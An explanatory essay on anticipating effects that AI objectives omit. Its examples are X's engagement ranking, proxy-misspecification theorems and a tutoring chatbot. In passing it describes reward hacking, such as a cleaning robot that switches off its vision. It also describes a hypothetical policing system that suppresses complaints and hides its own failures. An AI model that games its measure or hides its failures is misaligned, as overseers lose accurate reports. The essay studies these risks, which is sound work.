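# Anticipating the social, cultural, political and epistemic effects that an AI system's objective does not measure

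## What a narrow objective leaves out, and why it is hard to foresee

Companies train and tune AI systems to raise a few quantities they can measure, such as clicks, approval ratings or the share of tasks completed. The quantity that training raises is the system's objective function. When many people use such a system, it also changes what they know and believe, how they treat each other, what they write and make, and how their politics works. The objective usually leaves these changes out. Research on how to anticipate them is scattered across fields. AI safety researchers have studied what happens to the things an objective omits, sociologists have asked since the 1930s why actions have unexpected results, and technology policy researchers have asked how long a society can wait before acting.

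### A feed ranked by expected engagement

Take a social media platform that has to decide which posts a reader sees first. The social network X released the code for its version in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and has since added the filters and the model's configuration, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, sets out the method. A model predicts how likely the reader is to engage with each post, and the system adds those predictions up into one weighted score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions per post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the link and a decision to follow the author. In symbols:

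score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to it.

The weights in a ranking formula strongly affect which posts people see. When Twitter (now X) first published its formula in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In an invented example, readers have a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a bridge, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying, which gives a score of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.054 = 0.124. They have a 2% chance of liking a jibe at the other political party, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 2% chance of replying, which gives a score of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56. The formula ranks the jibe above the photograph, even though readers are five times as likely to like the photograph.

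Expected engagement is a proxy objective, which means it stands in for what the designers value and covers only part of it. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X's feed, says platforms treat engagement as the main sign of interest because it is easy to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The rest are the omitted attributes. Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is simple to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective.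 All four attributes count equally towards the total, so the choice depends on ease of measurement rather than importance. Because readers' attention and screen space are limited, further gains in revenue and quality eventually reduce diversity and well-being, which under certain conditions leaves people worse off than before the system started.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employment contracts, where a worker paid for one measurable output neglects the rest of the job. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places AI objectives in the same line of research.

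### Side effects and gamed scores

A side effect is a change the system causes that its objective neither rewards nor penalizes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has sockets and walls, and nobody will think of every item. Side effects can also be good, and there is no reason to prevent one that everyone likes. Amodei and colleagues still expect the average side effect to be bad, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want and a disruption moves it away from that state. This argument is weaker for public debate than for the furniture in a room, because nobody arranged public debate the way someone arranged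 the furniture.

The objective measures some harms to readers. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* puts the weight on a reported post at roughly −369. The formula therefore penalises a post that people report, but it rewards one that draws a reply, even if that post leaves readers slightly more contemptuous of their neighbours.

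Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the score rises without the result it was meant to measure. In a standard example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes switches off its vision so that it finds none. For the feed, Mintlify, which hosts documentation of X's scoring code, describes a rule that sets the weight on video views to zero in some cases, so that short looping clips do not collect artificially high scores. Once an engineer noticed that these views did not reflect real interest, a few lines of code fixed the problem. With a side effect, there may be nothing in the score to fix, because the system correctly predicted that readers would reply to the jibe.

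It is not always clear whether a measurement is wrong or has a side effect, and the angry reply could be a case of either. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the Stanford study, complains that platforms misread anger as a wish for more of the same. He is right if the platform meant engagement to measure interest, because the number is then inaccurate. But if the platform meant it to measure advertising revenue, the number is accurate and the anger is a side effect. An assessor therefore has to find out what the designers meant the number to measure.

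*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way a proxy can go wrong, by rewarding a step on the way to a goal as if it were the goal. In its main example, even a small reward for the intermediate step makes staying there for good the best-scoring strategy. Time spent on a feed looks like such a step. People open the app to find out how their friends are, and a system that maximises minutes gains nothing when they find out and leave.

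### Compared with what

To identify a system's effects, an assessor has to compare what happens with a baseline, the state of affairs without the system. Choosing that baseline is harder than it sounds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared possible baselines in small simulated worlds, with the aim of penalising an agent for disturbing its surroundings.

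The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system started. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi could not be undone. An assessor who compares society today with society before the feed existed makes a similar mistake, counting every election and recession in between as an effect of the feed.

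A better baseline is the world as it would have become had the system done nothing. Nobody can observe that for a society. Even in a simulation, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out, chance makes this baseline a distribution of possible worlds. Doing nothing may also be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Similarly, switching off a feed that newspapers have come to depend on for readers would not bring back the world before the feed.

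Another option is the stepwise baseline, the state that would have resulted if the system had skipped only its latest action. Platforms do something similar when they test each new version against the current one. This baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks some steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by projecting both the actual state and the baseline forward and comparing the futures, which is feasible in a grid of a few squares. A platform that only compares this month's ranking with last month's can drift a long way before any comparison shows it.

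In practice, researchers compare one feed with another. Epstein and his colleagues compared the algorithmic feeds of 715 X users with the same users' "Following" feeds, which contain posts from accounts they chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline. These comparisons can isolate how ranking affects what people see, but not how years of ranking have affected the people who write the posts, because both feeds draw on the same writers.

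### Social, political, cultural and epistemic effects

A political effect is a change in how people form political views, compete for power or govern. In a pre-registered audit, one whose design the researchers fixed in advance, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the reader's political out-group. Political effects often occur together with social effects, which are changes in how people regard and treat each other. In the same audit, readers said these posts made them feel worse about the other side.

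A cultural effect is a change in what people make and in the forms and styles they use. One small example is hashtag stuffing, which posters adopted because they thought a ranking rewarded it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that hashtag stuffing would do little under X's new system, and that people were already studying the new code to learn what gets a post seen. This shows writers responding to a ranking, but no source in this group measured how much the writing on the platform has changed as a result.

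An epistemic effect is a change in what people know, believe or can find out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the gap between engagement and truthfulness contributes to misinformation online. They take this claim from earlier work and do not test it, so it has the least direct evidence of the four examples here.

A platform's own metrics capture these effects poorly, partly because the effects are slow. A click registers in a second, while trust between neighbours may take years to wear down, longer than most product tests run. The effects can also be too small to detect in any one reader but still matter across a hundred million of them. The usual way to detect such small effects is an experiment that compares a treated group with an untreated one, but this works badly when both groups live in the same country and talk to each other.

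People also disagree about which changes are bad. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed showed less angry and partisan content, but it may have shown more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks political discussion is for, and no one can settle that with a metric. Epstein concedes that his team's remedy, a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values, carries a similar risk because it could end up echoing personal tastes.

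The last reason these effects are hard to foresee is that people's responses produce much of them. Readers reply, posters notice what gets replies and write more of it, and the model learns from the result. Each round influences the next, so an engineer who studies only the model sees only part of this feedback loop.

### Why nobody saw it coming

The bicycle advanced women's rights and the car led to edge-of-town retail parks, as the science writer Philip Ball observes in an essay on how poorly inventors foresee such things. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Most summaries list five sources; Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, counts complexity separately from ignorance. Applied to the ranked feed, they come out roughly like this:

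- Ignorance: nobody knows how months of hostile posts affect a reader. Complexity adds to it, since readers, posters and advertisers all react to one another.
- Error: the designers carry over a rule that used to hold, for instance that a reply means interest, as it mostly does among friends.
- The "imperious immediacy" of interests: the team needs this quarter's engagement to rise, and later results get no attention.
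- Basic values: a commitment such as "give people what they choose" settles the question before anyone asks what will follow.
- Public predictions: a forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Once posters know that replies count for 27 retweets, they fish for replies, and a reply no longer means what it did.

More research helps with ignorance and error, but it does little when interests or values keep people from looking at knowledge that may already be available. Ball concedes that a cynic who says the companies simply don't care "has a point". Public predictions are a particular problem for assessors, because a warning that people heed will look mistaken afterwards. Merton was not a fatalist, and he declined to make a general judgment about whether social planning can work.

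David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on, a society can still change a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later it knows enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this knowledge comes late because the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into their social and economic life.

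X's history suggests that an objective can become entrenched even in software, where an engineer can change a weight in an afternoon. helloai describes the 2023 system as a sprawl of services with hundreds of hand-made features, and its 2026 successor is more or less one neural network. The company rebuilt nearly everything and still ranks by weighted, predicted engagement. Its managers may simply be content with that objective, but advertisers, campaigns and full-time posters have also arranged their work around it, and that entrenchment is outside the code.

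Collingridge did not intend his dilemma as a reason for despair, though people often cite it as one. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature repeats the dilemma but skips his remedies, including keeping options open, making a technology less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment. They also see a gap in the dilemma's first half, because someone who lacks knowledge of a particular technology may still know enough about similar decisions to avoid a big mistake.

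### Three states of foresight

"Foreseen" and "unforeseen" are therefore too coarse. An assessor can stand in any of three positions towards an effect.

In the best case, the assessor can name a specific outcome and give it a probability. For example, they might predict that if a platform replaces its chronological feed with one ranked by engagement, there is an 85% chance that the share of political posts attacking the other side will rise within a month. The 85% is invented, but someone could defend a similar figure because Milli and colleagues measured nearly this quantity. Events can also prove the prediction wrong.

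Often the assessor knows only what kind of effect to expect, not its form, size or timing. In 2023 a careful person could have been confident that published weights would change how people write on Twitter, without knowing whether the change would be looping videos, staged quarrels or something else. Genus and Stirling refer to impacts that no one could foresee "with any particularity" but that still follow from the general direction of an innovation. Knowing the kind of effect may be enough to act on, and putting percentages on made-up details would add nothing to that knowledge.

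In the remaining case, unawareness, the assessor has not thought of the possibility and so gives it no probability at all. This differs from giving it a probability of zero, which requires considering the possibility and dismissing it. For example, a ranking team might list wasted time, poor recommendations and annoyed advertisers as possible harms, but never think that strangers could come to dislike each other more. Their list would look complete to them. Nobody can give an example of their own present unawareness, only of other people's or of their own in the past. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* makes the same distinction about the launch of the iPhone, when people could speculate about many of the impacts but not quantify them, while other impacts were completely unknown.

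These states describe what the assessor knows, and the effect itself may be the same in all three. Hostility between political camps could be missing from the ranking team's list, a vague worry to a sociologist, and a measured quantity to an auditor some years later. Much of the work of anticipation is progressing from overlooking an effect to suspecting it to measuring it, without overstating that progress.

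An assessor first establishes whether leaving something out of the objective is likely to matter, then lists the effects the objective might have and traces a pathway to each, the chain of causes that runs from the objective through people's responses. The assessor next uses models and tests, estimates what the list has missed, and chooses safeguards that work even when only the category of an effect is known. After release, the assessor watches indicators, which are measured quantities that should change if a predicted effect is occurring.

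## When leaving something out does harm

Every objective leaves something out, so an omission alone is no reason for alarm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI objective to a contract. Someone who orders 100 pounds of peas for next Tuesday does not write down that the peas must not be rotten, or that a hurricane excuses the seller. People who write objectives leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts. They don't think of every circumstance, each extra term takes time and money, nobody knows how to specify some things, and they plan to fill some gaps later. Custom and the courts can supply the missing terms about the peas, but nothing comparable fills the gaps in a ranking formula.

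An assessor needs to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of partial objectives gives exact conditions under which an omission does harm, and several papers from 2026 test or extend these conditions.

### The model and its two theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent a state of the world as s = (s₁, …, s_L), with one number for each of L attributes. A utility function U(s) gives the total worth of a state and rises with every attribute, while the proxy depends on only J of the attributes.

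Two limits restrict which states are possible. The first is a resource constraint, c(s) ≤ 0, where c measures how much of some shared resource a state uses. Since c rises with every attribute, once the resource runs out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The second is a lower bound b for each attribute. The system moves the world from state to state within these limits until the proxy is as high as possible. The proofs don't depend on any other details of how the system works.

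Theorem 1 concerns the omitted attributes. If the state settles at some point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

Every omitted attribute ends at its floor, even though the proxy does not penalize it. If a feed settled with the diversity of its posts still above the floor, the platform could cut diversity slightly and use the readers' freed attention for posts that bring in revenue. The proxy would rise, so the feed could not have been at the proxy's maximum. In symbols, lowering the omitted attribute sₖ by a small ε makes room to raise some covered attribute sⱼ by a small δ, and only the second change affects the proxy.

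Theorem 1 does not yet establish harm, because a floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 adds the value of what people lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if it eventually brings utility down to the level u or lower. The theorem connects two statements and proves that each implies the other:

- For every u, the set {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every increasing proxy that covers fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

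Compact means, roughly, that changing the world further and further in one direction eventually either exceeds the available resources or brings utility below u. In such a world, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will bring people's utility down to any given level, however low. Given some technical conditions, a world qualifies if each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is, as is often the case in ordinary life.

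### The feed in numbers

The four attributes of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender are ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the proxy is A + B. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents the limit on attention and screen space. The original example begins with a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and well-being. The starting point, path and minimum values of 0 used below are not from the paper and are there only to make the arithmetic easy to check.

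| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation does people good. The chronological feed earned little and its posts drew few worthwhile exchanges, so giving up a little diversity raises both considerably. After (5, 5, 5, 5), further optimisation lowers utility, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) the whole gain has gone. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.14 but lowers utility by almost 1.9.

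Early gains therefore do not show that an objective is safe. If a platform tested its new ranking between the first and second rows, users could truthfully say that the feed had improved overall, even though the platform was heading for the outcome in the fourth row. Diversity and well-being were falling from the first step, so measuring either would have revealed the decline while users still thought the feed was better overall.

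Whether the end state counts as a loss also depends on whose utility U represents. Someone who gives revenue and quality double weight would score the start at 18 and the end at 28.3, and so would see an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single human's preferences and leave combining many people's preferences to future work, which is a large omission when the effects are political or cultural.

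The loss in this example is also limited, unlike the loss in Theorem 2. The paper presents the example as a case of that theorem, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. Pushing diversity below zero would free no attention, since the square of a negative number is positive. The proxy's maximum therefore stays at a utility of 14.1, however low the floors are.

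### Attributes that do not compete

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on being able to increase a covered attribute by reducing the omitted one. This swap is not possible if the two do not compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains a distinction that economists make when they study workers with several tasks. Tasks are substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes further effort on the other easier. Removing spam accounts from a social network may be an example of complements, since it improves both the quality of engagement and the community.

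If well-being simply followed engagement quality, so that D always equalled B and took up no attention of its own, maximising A + B would end with revenue, quality and well-being all at 7.07 and diversity at 0. Well-being would do fine even though the objective still omits it, and utility would be 21.2, higher than any state in the original example could reach.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a past correlation between a proxy and an unmeasured effect, such as happier communities on days with more replies, as limited evidence, because the data come from before anyone maximised the proxy. An assessor therefore has to check whether the link would survive the choices the proxy will drive. Replies and goodwill, for instance, may rise together only until a ranking rewards replies and the extra ones come from quarrels. The paper also cautions that these mechanisms don't imply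 that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

Another assumption of the model is that the system pursues only the proxy. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) relax this assumption but keep a fixed budget of effort. Their system puts a weight λ on the measured score and 1 − λ on what its designer wants. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should, that they usually get less, and that the result falls short of the best possible one. They conclude that reward hacking, in their broad sense of neglecting whatever the evaluation does not cover, is structural rather than a bug that engineers can patch.

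Showing that a system falls short of the best outcome does not show that it does harm. The four-attribute feed fits Wang and Huang's model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With equal weights on all four attributes and an invented λ of one half, the feed settles near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where utility is 19, compared with an ideal of 20 and a starting value of 16. A system that even partly reflects its designers' wider aims can therefore neglect diversity and still leave people better off than they were at the start. A plain engagement formula reflects none of those wider aims, so it belongs at the more harmful end of the model's range, with λ close to 1.

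### Better conditions for harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but thinks that compactness, the condition in Theorem 2, is the wrong test for harm. He has two objections.

First, the floors can limit the damage enough to leave people better off. Neth imagines a world with only happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, both have a floor of 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. People who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, end up worse off, but people who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, end up slightly better off because beauty reached its floor before the loss of beauty exceeded the gain in happiness. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people gain or lose.

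The second objection is that compactness rules out reasonable views about value. Many people would say that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If so, every state is at least as good as that limit, and the set in Theorem 2 contains every feasible state. This set extends downward without end, so it is not compact. Yet proxies can fail even when there is a worst case. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to keep the utility of happiness and beauty between 0 and 1, and maximising happiness still leads to the same lopsided outcome as before.

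He also gives a case where the omission is harmless. Utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. People value x, but a unit of y uses the same share of the limit and adds twice as much utility. The best choice is therefore to put everything into y, and maximizing the proxy gives the same result.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. "Minimal Balance" holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. "Actual Balance" is stronger. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Under Actual Balance, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Neth's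 example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing somewhat slighter papers might be worthwhile for a while, but no number of worthless ones would make up for having stopped doing research that matters.

The feed satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Neth calls the gap in utility between the best state and the proxy's end state the ideal proxy loss, here 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. The actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the end state, here 16 − 14.1 = 1.9. The ideal loss is the most utility a designer should give up to learn the true utility function and maximise it instead.

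The feed does not satisfy Actual Balance as Neth defines it. A feed with no diversity but healthy well-being could still be better than the start, with a utility of up to 17.3, and so could a feed with no well-being but healthy diversity. People still end up worse off because optimizing the proxy drives both down. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. The argument works as long as every state with all the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the present, and in the feed the best such state scores 14.1.

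Neth's version is easier to use in practice because an assessor only has to judge whether things would be worse than today if the omitted attributes fell as low as they can go, whatever else improved. People who disagree about exact trade-offs may still agree on that judgment, and it doesn't require them to put numbers on well-being or describe unlimited harm.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

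Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the missing attributes to an objective may not be enough to prevent harm. They study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute that people care about and differ from true utility only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another.

Suppose the platform learns to measure all four attributes and maximises 10A + B + C + D, giving revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute. Under the same attention limit, the feed ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), where utility is 12.8. This is lower than at the start and lower than under the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being, so an objective that includes every attribute can do more harm than one that omits some.

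Cross and colleagues' general result applies when the range of possible states is bounded. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute means lowering another. A tradeoff proxy that drives utility down to a level η or below exists if and only if some state on the frontier has utility η or less. In the feed, the worst frontier state puts everything into a single attribute, as in (10, 0, 0, 0), and has utility 10, so some proxy that responds to all four attributes would take the feed there. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate between the two, the agent serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

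A tradeoff proxy at least reaches the frontier, so it wastes nothing. It produces the worst state of all only if the range of possible states has a peculiar shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that agree with people's values almost everywhere. At an imaginary railway junction with two trains and two switches, people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. If a proxy matches the first three values exactly but gives the collision a 1, a system that maximises it crashes the trains. In their model of a continuous world, such a proxy exists however strict the test of agreement, because the error can be confined to an arbitrarily small region around the worst outcome. They acknowledge that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely, and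 that the one in their continuous proof is contrived. The lopsided revenue weight is a more ordinary danger, since a company has reasons to choose it.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* approaches the problem from the side of information. It considers a very capable system with an objective that judges only outcomes and that its designer fixes in advance. For maximising this objective to be safe, the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that

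I ≥ (1/p) × KL(v ‖ q).

I is the number of bits that the objective carries about what the designer really wants. The lowest value that still counts as safe is v, and q is roughly the value of the world after a capable system has maximised an arbitrary objective. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The average chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to reach, if it tried, is p.

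The factor 1/p is there because a single safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable. The objective then has to specify another, so it needs something like a contingency plan with about 1/p entries. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs a company's software. Describing one complete outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which no designer could supply.

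This conclusion depends heavily on q and p, which nobody has measured for a real system. With invented values of 0.5 for v, 0.01 for q and one in a million for p, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less data than a typical phone photograph. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human values are more regular than that, since someone who dislikes one rigged election can be expected to dislike another. An extended version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value. The paper argues that the requirement could remain enormous even then, but leaves a fuller treatment of such regularities to later work. The formula is better evidence that specifying a safe objective could take a very large amount of information than that it must.

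The paper's other result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy with very little information in it can improve on the starting point if the system does not optimise it too hard. The proof requires only that some of the policies open to a system with no information are better than others, and it considers a system that is penalised for straying from those policies. Stopping the feed at a proxy score of 10, when it could reach 14.1, has the same effect. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. The theorem guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation pressure exists but gives no way to find it. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, for instance with quantilizers, which choose among the better options rather than always choosing the best.

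### Changing the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for the designer to give the system a new proxy at regular intervals. They first consider a system that holds every omitted attribute fixed, which is the idea behind impact penalties. That would be too strict for the feed, because holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no attention for raising anything else.

The designer chooses by "sensitivity", meaning how much utility an attribute adds per unit of the resource it uses:

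sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ).

In the feed, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being about 0.07, so A + B was the right objective at the start. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal, and the designer should stop. A designer who notices only at (7, 7, 1, 1) should switch to maximising C + D. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility as long as the state stays close to where the designer chose it. The proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Without the first assumption, the designer's safest move is to switch the system off at once.

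Neth replies that designers could not calculate the sensitivities without measuring well-being, and the lack of that measurement created the problem. They would also have to know how much well-being matters at each moment. He suggests a more modest policy, which he calls chill optimization: use the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. The designer then has to know only whether utility is rising or falling. Neth admits that even this is hard, because effects can arrive late and things can get worse for other reasons.

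*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also recommends continual updating, because a system could then ask its designer about doubtful outcomes as they come up. The paper leaves open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the theory cannot say

Even if an assessor has established that the attributes compete, that the omitted ones can fall a long way, and that people would miss them, the theory does not predict which omitted attribute will fall first. From (5, 5, 5, 5), the feed could give up diversity and reach (6.1, 6.1, 0, 5), which would make it monotonous but friendly, or give up well-being and reach (6.1, 6.1, 5, 0), which would make it varied but miserable to live with. In both cases the proxy is 12.2 and utility is 17.2. Wang and Huang offer an index that developers can calculate before release to predict which qualities a system will over- or under-supply,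 but it gives every unmeasured quality the same score.

The theorems also give no timescale. They describe where optimisation ends, and Neth points out that any claim about its speed would need further assumptions about the path it takes. A platform might reach the turning point in a month or never get near it.

The theorems also don't describe how the loss comes about. The model includes a limit on attention but no readers or posters, so it leaves out behavior such as staging a quarrel to get replies or leaving the site in disgust. The theorems hold for every omitted attribute, including those nobody has thought of, but someone has to supply the list of L attributes, and an assessor can only look for losses on that list.

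## Listing the effects an objective might have

An assessor can list possible effects more systematically by starting from the objective than by brainstorming harms, because any effect the objective leaves out falls outside one of its limits.

### The limits of a tutoring chatbot

An objective measures certain things, over a certain period, for certain people. The assessor writes down these three limits, then asks what anyone values that falls outside each one.

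Suppose a company sells a tutoring chatbot to secondary schools and tunes it to raise the star rating pupils give at the end of a session. The objective measures only satisfaction, in one session, among pupils who leave a rating. The assessor therefore asks what else a session is for, which effects will matter next month or in ten years, and who else the tutor affects.

The description of the objective has to be literal. The tutor's objective does not measure learning, even though the company may believe that the tutor helps pupils learn. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) imagine a policing system trained to minimise reported crime. Reports fall at first and policing seems to improve. As the system becomes more capable, it keeps the figure falling by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. An assessor who had written "crime"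 instead of "reported crime" would have had no reason to consider that the system might suppress complaints.

For the tutor, a first attempt might produce this list:

| Beyond which limit | Candidate effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Pupils give high ratings to sessions in which the tutor did the work, and learn less from their homework | Epistemic |
| What it counts | Pupils become surer of wrong answers because the tutor agreed with them | Epistemic |
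| What it counts | Shy pupils ask questions they would never ask in class | Social (good) |
| Period | Pupils who solved a problem with the tutor cannot solve it alone a month later | Epistemic |
| Period | Pupils stop attempting a problem before they ask for help | Epistemic |
| People | Pupils whom the tutor serves badly leave without rating it, so it improves only for those who stay | Social |
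| People | Pupils ask their classmates for help less often | Social |
| People | Teachers see tidy homework and no longer know which topics confuse the class | Epistemic |
| Period and people | Essays from many schools come to share one structure and the same few examples | Cultural |
| Period and people | A generation learns a disputed episode of history from one account and carries it into its politics | Political |

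These effects are possible, but some may never happen. Each entry identifies who would change and how, so that someone could check it later. The shy pupils are on the list because a decision about the tutor has to weigh its good side effects too. The effects in the last two rows are easy to overlook because they lie beyond two limits at once, and no single pupil's rating or exam result would reveal either.

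An assessor working alone can draw up a list this way, but it will leave out effects they did not think of. Published taxonomies, other people, language models and archives of past harms can all supply some of the missing effects.

### Published taxonomies

Clarke and Whittlestone read widely on AI's effects on society and picked out those that could still matter in the far future, a hundred years or more from now. They clustered these effects into five areas and looked for both good and bad possibilities in each. An assessor can turn every area into a question about the system at hand:

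| Area | Examples from Clarke and Whittlestone | A question about the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Automated research speeds up discovery; dangerous technologies arrive faster than governments can regulate them | Do more pupils go on to study science, or fewer? |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation helps countries find common ground; automated military decisions escalate a conflict by accident | Do pupils still practise settling a disagreement with a classmate? |
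| Power and inequality | Growth reduces poverty; firms with the most data and computing power pull further ahead | Does one company end up deciding how schools teach a subject? |
| Epistemic processes | AI gives early warning of epidemics; personalised persuasion splits people into groups that cannot talk to each other | Do pupils check the tutor against another source? |
| Values | AI helps people reason about moral questions; AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future | Whose values does a pupil hear when asking the tutor a moral question? |

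The question about power adds an effect missing from the first list. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a feedback loop in which a firm with more data builds better products, wins more customers and so collects more data. A tutoring company could grow in the same way until its product, rather than schools or ministries, determined how pupils learn to write essays.

The taxonomy fits a tutor poorly in other respects. Because it includes only effects of lasting importance, such as nuclear escalation, it leaves out an effect that harms one cohort of pupils and then fades. None of its five areas is devoted to culture, so an assessor using its headings could easily miss that pupils' essays are starting to look alike.

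*LLM Harms* (2025) sorts the harms of large language models into those that arise before deployment, those in the output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and harms in particular applications. The last group includes impacts on the educational system. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository as a database that gathers risks from many published frameworks and sorts them by cause and domain. Some laws also list risks that companies must consider.

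A heading such as "educational system impacts" gives only the kind of effect. An assessor who reads it is reminded to think about schools, but still has to work out what would happen in them.

### Asking other people

In a futures wheel, a group writes a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring. If the change is "pupils do their homework with the tutor", the first ring might include teachers no longer being able to tell which topics confuse the class. Teachers might respond by setting more tests, which would leave less time for discussion. Few people would think of that last effect in one step. Consequence scanning is a similar exercise in which a product team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a feature, then decides which to encourage and which to reduce.

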